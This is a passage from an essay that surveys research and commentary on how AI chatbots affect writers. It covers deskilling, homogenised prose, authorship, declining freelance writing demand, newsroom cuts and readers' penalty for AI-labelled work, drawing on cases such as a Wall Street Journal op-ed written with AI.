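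The discouraging findings are no firmer. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that the study needed about 159 participants. They add that weaker connectivity might reflect lower motivation or a change of strategy, and that reciting a sentence is a poor test of learning. They also found that the study's results show the former ChatGPT users quoting more accurately than the other group in the fourth session, while its discussion says they quoted less accurately. Their best objection is that if relying on a tool builds up what the study calls cognitive debt, the search-engine group should have built up some too, but those participants quoted their essays as well as the people with no tools. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported that outside scientists quickly warned against reading too much into the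 experiment. On their website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the researchers themselves call the work preliminary and say that it may not apply beyond essays written for education.

Better evidence of deskilling comes from research on tasks other than writing. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. The researchers varied the cost of each request, and people asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse once the AI was gone, and worse than their assisted scores would have predicted. People who did more of the reasoning themselves while help was available improved more. Weaker solvers may simply have asked for more help, though the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later gains.

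If the same holds for writing, the effect of a chatbot depends on how much of the work the writer still does when help takes almost no effort to get. A logic puzzle is hard because of the reasoning, so an AI that supplies a step takes away the exercise. Recalling the word "soars" is a much smaller part of writing a column. By 2025, Manjoo was also talking through what a column would argue with a chatbot, which is a larger part of the work, although they brought their own ideas.

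It is also unclear whether people can limit their reliance on AI. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility of a cycle in which people delegate work, become less able to do it and so delegate more. The study doesn't demonstrate that decline, but it does report that more senior students and those with more experience of AI weren't automatically more careful with it. Manjoo had plenty of experience too, and their own rule for checking had loosened by 2025.

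### Sameness and ownership

The Volokh Conspiracy post also predicted that chatbots would stifle literary innovation, "even with word selection", because they can only repeat what people have already written. Researchers call the result homogenisation, the tendency of texts written with the same AI tools to resemble one another. Doshi and Hauser found that writers who took ideas from GPT-4 produced better stories individually, but that the stories were more alike than those of people who worked alone. This result is awkward for Manjoo's side because these participants wrote every sentence themselves.

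Kosmyna and colleagues found that essays written without tools differed from one another far more than essays written with ChatGPT did. Essays written with a search engine were also rather alike. Many of those on philanthropy discussed homelessness, probably because it ranked high in the search results. Any source that everyone consults can make essays more alike, but a chatbot can also write the sentences.

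The sameness may not put readers off. Res Obscura's *What is happening to writing?* (2026) describes an essay about AI and work that had reached 84 million views on X, although AI had obviously written large parts of it, and suggests that the formulaic style may have helped. The technology writer Molly White dislikes that style. In *Thoughts tagged "artificial intelligence"*, White describes telling a language model to revise a talk without changing its voice or tone, and getting back bland prose in what White calls the "LLM voice".

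Manjoo's method gives a chatbot less room to do this, because the chatbot suggests words and Manjoo writes the sentences. When they took its first suggestion, as with "soars", they took the word it would probably offer anyone else. But they also used it to replace a cliché of their own, "pay the piper". People wrote stale prose long before chatbots, and a picky writer can get away from it by asking a chatbot for ten alternatives.

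Manjoo had also wondered whether what they wrote with AI was still their own work. Two small studies of students suggest that the answer depends on who writes the draft. *NIRVANA* (2026) groups students by how they used AI on an essay. "Lead Authors" felt more ownership than "Collaborators", who asked the AI more questions, and "Vibe Writers", who had it generate the whole essay and finished much sooner. Manjoo writes like a Lead Author but also asks the AI questions, as Collaborators did. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), students with limited access to AI felt more ownership than those with unlimited access. Only a quarter of the unlimited group would have submitted the essay as their own work. Neither result measures whether students could write the next essay alone.

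### How much writers delegate in 2026

Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, has a stricter version of Manjoo's routine. In *An Update On How I Use AI To Help With Techdirt*, Masnick (2026) describes writing every article himself and then running the full draft through an editing tool he built. He has instructed it to challenge his facts and assumptions but leave his style alone. On one draft about a judge's misleading quotation, the tool flagged that readers had to get through four paragraphs to reach his best material, the kind of problem Manjoo asks about. Another part of the tool only looks for weaknesses in his arguments. Masnick most values the features that make his work harder, and a colleague still reviews each piece before it is published. He has also tried several times to get AI to write a passable Techdirt article, and says it still can't.

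Masnick's practice largely meets The Volokh Conspiracy's objection about editors, because the software sees the piece only after he has done the work. Manjoo's practice doesn't meet it, because they show the software unfinished drafts. Masnick also gets criticism of the argument itself, which Manjoo thought chatbots couldn't provide in 2025. He uses newer models and says their objections are often, though not always, right.

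One reader replied in Techdirt's comments that even this much help would remove the quirks that make a writer recognisable, since writers start avoiding a habit once it is pointed out. Another answered that human editors do the same, and that many publications end up with a house tone. Masnick objected that his tool doesn't comment on tone. The first reader has a point about any editor who is always available, but that is a reason to choose carefully what to ask, as Masnick already does.

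Tim O'Reilly goes further in an August 2026 essay for O'Reilly Media, the technology publisher he founded, arguing that AI is a medium, like photography, and that people will learn to make good work with it. He compares it to an electric bicycle whose motor helps only while the rider pedals, but admits that AI also works when the user makes no effort. For routine posts about his interviews and events, Claude produces a first draft from the transcript and O'Reilly rewrites it. For this essay, he gave Claude a 300-word prompt, got back a 660-word draft and turned that into about 3,000 words, of which he thinks 40 or 50 are Claude's. He says the essay probably took him considerably longer than it would have unaided.

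That count makes the essay a better argument for careful rewriting than for letting AI write. The count also understates Claude's part, because Claude suggested that Manjoo respond to Ted Chiang's essay on AI and art, and the response became a large part of the argument. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, accepted that AI may be a medium but replied that, if so, writing with it produces something different from writing without it, just as a camera doesn't produce paintings.

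Others think writers work out what to say by drafting. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, whom O'Reilly quotes, values writing mostly for the process, and compares using AI to "having a robot run a marathon for you". Bruce Schneier, a security expert, calls the policy memos he assigns to students "gym tasks, not work tasks", in a passage that Willison posted in July 2026. He thinks the students need the exercise even though the world doesn't need more policy memos. In *Generative Legal Minds*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, a woman describes spending ten minutes on an email asking writing tutors to come to a training session. By the time she signs off, she often finds she is asking for something different from what she had in mind.

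Mike Taylor, a consultant, considers himself a counterexample. AI drafts most of his blog posts, and he revises sections and changes the structure. Entis (2026) defends him in *In Defense of AI Writing*, arguing that some people have something compelling to say but aren't great writers. This is fair, since people also think by talking, building things and arguing with colleagues. But Entis's argument doesn't help people who discover what they want to argue by drafting it, as many columnists do.

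The Wall Street Journal has nevertheless accepted AI drafting on its opinion pages. Gasda (2026) recounts in *How to save writing from AI* that the paper defended running an AI-generated column by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller. Paul Gigot, who edits those pages, said the question was whether a contributor's piece reflects "an author's original argument" and whether the author has the standing to make it. Manjoo would easily pass that test, but so would someone who hadn't chosen a single word, provided the argument was theirs. At The Volokh Conspiracy itself, the law professor Orin Kerr had AI compare two transcripts of Aaron Burr's 1807 treason trial. In *What To Do With AI-Generated Legal Scholarship?*, Kerr (2026) asks whether that makes him the author of the resulting memo, a co-author or "just a prompter".

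All of these people learned to write before chatbots existed. In a post excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *Blackman: AI Freezes The Law Professor's Scholarly Voice* (2026), law professor Josh Blackman worries about writers who won't have done so. He heard a colleague describe training AI on all his past publications so that it would write in his style. A new scholar has no past publications to train it on, and may never develop a style without an AI's help. Manjoo could tell a chatbot that its idea was stupid because they had spent years coming up with ideas and rejecting them. Asking a chatbot for a compelling place to start is probably the part of Manjoo's routine that beginners should be slowest to copy.

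## Whether AI takes writers' work

Anita Felicelli, a novelist and critic, at first hoped, like Manjoo and Zinoman, that AI would push human writers to be more original. In the Los Angeles Times, she recalls thinking that "the stylists, the eccentrics" would stand out once machines produced simple sentences and formulaic plots. Then she realised that ghostwriting, one of her day jobs, would "almost certainly become automated". A novelist who loses ghostwriting work may be unable to afford to write another novel, even if no machine can write a decent one. Manjoo offers no answer to this problem in his column.

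Felicelli's mother, who has had a long career in tech, told her that machines will always need people to control them, and that maybe 60 per cent of people would move into editing and supervising them. She meant this as reassurance, but it doesn't account for the other 40 per cent.

The technology critic Brian Merchant wrote that creative workers are angry because they know "how bosses will use AI against them", not because they fear it will get so good that they may as well quit. He compared them to the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines two centuries ago because, in his telling, factory owners were using the machines to cut their pay. The blogger Kevin Drum quoted Merchant in Jabberwocking's *ChatGPT can train itself on your book. Deal with it* and replied that bosses can use AI this way only if it performs as well as humans. One of Drum's readers, Doctor Jay, pointed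 out that AI doesn't have to be as good, because it is so much cheaper.

The reader was right, at least about what employers will try. Around the time of ChatGPT's launch, the technology news site CNET quietly began publishing articles written with AI. According to CJR's *Is AI software a partner for journalism, or a disaster?* (2023), many contained errors and some contained plagiarism, and CNET's owner paused the project only after another site, Futurism, exposed it. BuzzFeed's share price more than doubled after news that it would use OpenAI's software for quizzes and personalised content, although its chief executive told staff the plan wasn't about cutting jobs.

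*13 things journalists need to know about AI* quotes Max Read, a former editor at Gawker, who suggests assuming that any story about AI in use is, "beneath everything else, a story about labor automation". He includes both tools that let journalists do more with less and software that replaces them outright, and he thinks both "suck". Jack Shafer, then Politico's media columnist, was much less worried. CJR quotes him as writing that journalism exists "to serve readers", not to give reporters and editors a paycheck, and that newsrooms should welcome AI if it helps them do that.

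Shafer's argument doesn't help Manjoo much, though Shafer may well be right about what journalism is for. Manjoo bet that AI would help writers more than it competed with them. Readers could get better newspapers from half as many journalists, and that would be a success by Shafer's test.

### Helpful software and smaller staffs

AI can help every writer in an office produce more and still eliminate some of their jobs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company employs 20 writers who each produce four articles a week, or 80 in all. With a chatbot, each writer produces five. If the company still wants 80 articles a week, it needs only 16 writers. If it wants 100, it keeps all 20, and if it wants 120, it has to hire four more.

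Even when the staff shrinks to 16, the chatbot hasn't written any articles by itself, and the remaining staff can truthfully say that it helps them. The number of jobs depends on how much more writing people want to pay for. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's study finished their writing tasks in 40 per cent less time, so they could do about two-thirds more in a day. Demand for such tasks would have to grow by the same amount to keep everyone busy, though most writing jobs also include work that a chatbot doesn't speed up, such as interviewing people.

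Demand might grow that much if writing became cheap enough. But another of Drum's readers observed that price usually doesn't limit how much people read or watch. A company might pay for ten times as many product descriptions, but a newspaper's subscribers have limited time to read.

Some freelancers can see both effects in their own work. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) is an interview study of how 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who use generative AI understand its effect on the market for what they sell. It calls their situation an "adoption bind".

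### Freelance writing after ChatGPT

Freelance platforms are a good place to look for early effects, because clients there hire for small jobs and can stop at any time. Most researchers compare changes in the work most exposed to AI after ChatGPT's release with changes in less exposed work over the same months, which helps separate the effect of AI from a general slump.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci and colleagues report that posts for easily automated writing and coding jobs fell by 21 per cent relative to those for manual-intensive jobs within eight months. According to The Decoder, they used 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023, and writing jobs fell most, by about 30 per cent.

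Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found a much smaller effect on Upwork, one of the largest of these platforms. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that freelancers in text-heavy work such as copyediting and proofreading won about 2 per cent fewer new contracts a month after ChatGPT's release and earned about 5 per cent less. Their data covered only the first six to eight months after the release, and the declines were still growing when that period ended.

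The 30 per cent and 2 per cent figures are compatible because Demirci and colleagues counted the jobs that clients posted, while Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed the work that individual freelancers won. If some freelancers give up, those who stay can each lose little work even as the total shrinks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research suggesting that this happened in writing and translation. The number of active freelancers fell more slowly than the number of jobs, so competition still got worse.

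Manjoo's optimism has more support in freelancing as a whole. In *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues sorted job posts into 116 groups of skills and found that total demand rose after ChatGPT's launch. The growth came only in work that AI complemented or didn't affect. Demand for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, was 20 to 50 per cent below its earlier trend, and jobs lasting one to three weeks fell most. Growth in other freelance work does little to help a copywriter who can't do it.

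The newest figures come from *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), in which Chin, Kala and colleagues, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients hire freelancers to do. Content writing accounted for 14.5 per cent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, but only 1.3 per cent of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026, down from about 1.8 per cent a year earlier. Between early 2023 and early 2025, content-writing posts had already fallen at more than twice the rate of Upwork posts overall.

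Chin and colleagues think that people may now use ChatGPT to draft the blog posts, marketing copy and product descriptions they would once have commissioned. If so, customers are replacing writers directly, with no boss involved. The comparison can't prove this, because it is descriptive and the ChatGPT users and Upwork clients aren't matched. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 fit the pattern, either losing share while being relatively common in ChatGPT or gaining share while being relatively rare there, but the other 20 did the opposite. Both companies have an interest in showing that freelancers still have a future, and the paper stresses that they do, which makes its bad news about content writing more believable.

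Company spending is also consistent with AI replacing freelance work, though the evidence is weaker. beSpacific's *Payrolls to Prompts* includes a summary of research by Ryan Stevens of Ramp, an expense-management platform. Freelance marketplaces' share of client companies' spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while AI providers' share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. Even if all the spending lost by freelancers had gone to AI, it would account for less than a fifth of the AI spending. The figures also cover all kinds of freelance work, not just writing, and begin a year before ChatGPT was released.

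### Payrolls and newsrooms

Salaried workers are harder to study because employers rarely dismiss someone as soon as part of the job gets easier. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at payroll records in 2025. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) summarises the payroll evidence as showing that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI fell sharply relative to that of older workers, while employment of experienced workers was broadly stable and wages changed little.

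Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, also in 2025, linked surveys of Danish workers to administrative records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours in any of 11 exposed occupations, including journalism. The countries and methods differ, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier findings. Employers can stop hiring beginners without cutting anyone's pay or hours, and Denmark may have been slower to change. But the Danish result is a good reason not to treat the collapse in freelance posts as a forecast for newsrooms.

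It is hard to tell from outside why a newsroom shrinks. In April 2023, Insider laid off 10 per cent of its workforce, soon after its editor, Nicholas Carlson, sent a memo encouraging staff to experiment with ChatGPT. The company told Gizmodo that the cuts had nothing to do with ChatGPT. That is easy to believe, since the staff had barely started using it and Carlson had forbidden them to publish text it wrote.

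In May 2025 the company, by then called Business Insider again, cut another 21 per cent of its staff. Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, posted a passage from the memo announcing the cuts. In it, the company boasted that over 70 per cent of employees regularly used the business version of ChatGPT, with a goal of 100 per cent, and that it was building libraries of prompts to help them work "faster, smarter, and better". One person replied that the company was evidently getting rid of the 21 per cent who didn't use AI, but nothing in the passage supports that.

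Barbara Peng, the chief executive, gave other reasons. She told staff that the company had to be able to withstand extreme drops in traffic outside its control, and that it was leaving most of its shopping business because that relied on search. Announcing layoffs and promoting ChatGPT in the same memo suggests that managers hoped fewer people could do more, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT was doing the work of anyone who left.

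AI may still have contributed to cuts like these by keeping readers away from publishers' sites. The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* reports that Google search traffic to publishers fell by a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, and describes AI services that answer questions so fully that users never visit the original article. These services send few readers to publishers. 404 Media's *The Media's Pivot to AI Is Not Real* counts about 1,600 page views and one paid subscriber from ChatGPT in the site's first two years or so. Reporters can lose their jobs this way even if no software could have written their stories. Manjoo's 2023 forecast was about whether AI could compete with good work, and didn't account for this loss of readers.

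### What a human byline is worth

Manjoo's main defence against all this was that audiences care whether a person made the thing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans tested this by showing people the same text under different labels, in 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Lewis (2026) reprints their abstract in *Selling Advice*. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that telling people AI had helped to produce a piece of creative writing lowered their ratings by an average of 6.2 per cent. The researchers also presented the AI as more human, or the work as a collaboration, but nothing they tried reliably removed the penalty.

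*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) reports a smaller experiment, in which 254 people read a very short story by Anthropic's Claude. Some saw it credited to a human writer, some to Claude and some to nobody. The average rating out of seven was 4.72 with the human label and 4.52 with the AI label. That gap of about 4 per cent is not far from the larger experiment's 6.2. It was not statistically reliable, but Todasco and Cesare say their experiment was too small to detect effects of that size. People guessed that the human had spent about two and a half hours on the story and the AI six minutes, and those who imagined more effort tended to enjoy the story more.

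So Manjoo was right that people prefer human work, at least in creative writing, but the preference looks weak. A publisher who can get an article for a small fraction of the price might accept readers liking it 6 per cent less, or not tell them that AI wrote it. But the people in these experiments didn't have to pay for anything, and they hadn't followed the author for years. A columnist's regular readers might react much more strongly.

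An August 2026 column in The Wall Street Journal by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller was closer to a real test. He attacked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, his former protégé, for intervening in the bond market. Readers noticed phrases that sounded like a chatbot, and the detection tool Pangram classified the column as AI-written. Druckenmiller told the news site NOTUS that "of course" he had used AI. *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI* (Stein, 2026) quotes him as saying that he now writes everything this way "for the same reason I use a calculator when I do math problems".

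Many of Druckenmiller's intended readers didn't mind that he had used AI. Peck (2026) reports in *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* that people in finance paid more attention to his criticism of Bessent than to his style. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, joked that using AI was "the sickest burn of 2026", since he hadn't even wasted his own time explaining why Bessent was wrong.

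Others objected strongly to the Journal's handling of the column. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, points out that the paper didn't tell readers about the AI when it published the column, or add a note after Druckenmiller confirmed it. The investor Jason Calacanis called the lack of disclosure "unforgivable". Alex Mahadevan of Poynter agreed that readers should have been told, and added that the column wasn't well written. According to LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, the union and some staff at the paper, where the newsroom and opinion pages follow different rules, worried about the precedent.

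Dhawan (2026), in *AI writing is A-ok if you're a billionaire*, sees a double standard. The novelists Mia Ballard and Jerry Falade lost lucrative book deals after they were accused of using AI. But wealth and fame don't explain every case. The Financial Times added a disapproving note to a column by Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, because someone had used AI to shorten his draft. Part of the difference was due to house rules, since the FT bans AI from the writing process and the Journal's opinion pages don't.

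Manjoo had asked who cares about a computer's opinion. Druckenmiller's readers wanted the opinion of a man who had spent decades betting on bonds, not a computer's, and they got it. Many of them didn't care who had chosen the words. Joe Weisenthal, a Bloomberg podcast host whom Nover quotes, noted that prominent people have long published columns "entirely written by some underling". With AI, they can still publish under their own names but no longer need underlings such as Felicelli, a novelist who takes this work to pay the bills.

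### Writers without a following

Manjoo writes a bylined column. Readers who come for Manjoo's opinions keep Manjoo in work, but most people who write for a living have no such readers.

Doing good work may not make up for this. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers with the best records on Upwork lost more contracts and earnings than others in the same occupation. They suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. A five-star rating helps clients find good work, but it doesn't make them want to hear from a particular person, so it is worth less once adequate work is cheap everywhere.

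A following can also help a writer who is accused of using AI. H.M. Wolfe, who writes science-fiction romances, faced accusations much like those against Ballard and Falade soon after signing a seven-figure deal. Dhawan attributes Wolfe's survival to firm denials, devoted fans and doubts about detection software. An unknown writer may have only the denial, and has to persuade editors that the work isn't AI while competing with AI on price.

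Some writers without a known name are still protected by what they know. Mike Mallazzo, a journalist turned ghostwriter and newsletter author, thinks AI already beats even great human writers at all-knowing summaries of a subject. Mallazzo (2026), in *The Thinking is All That’s Left*, expects reporting, analysis drawn from experience, and humour to stay scarce. But local reporters still need a newspaper that can afford to send them to council meetings.

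Mallazzo's model of a writer safe from AI is Matt Levine, a finance columnist whose jokes draw on a couple of decades of experience. Manjoo, too, had spent more than a decade in journalism before the Times hired them. If the payroll findings hold for writing, the early jobs in which people gain such experience are most at risk.
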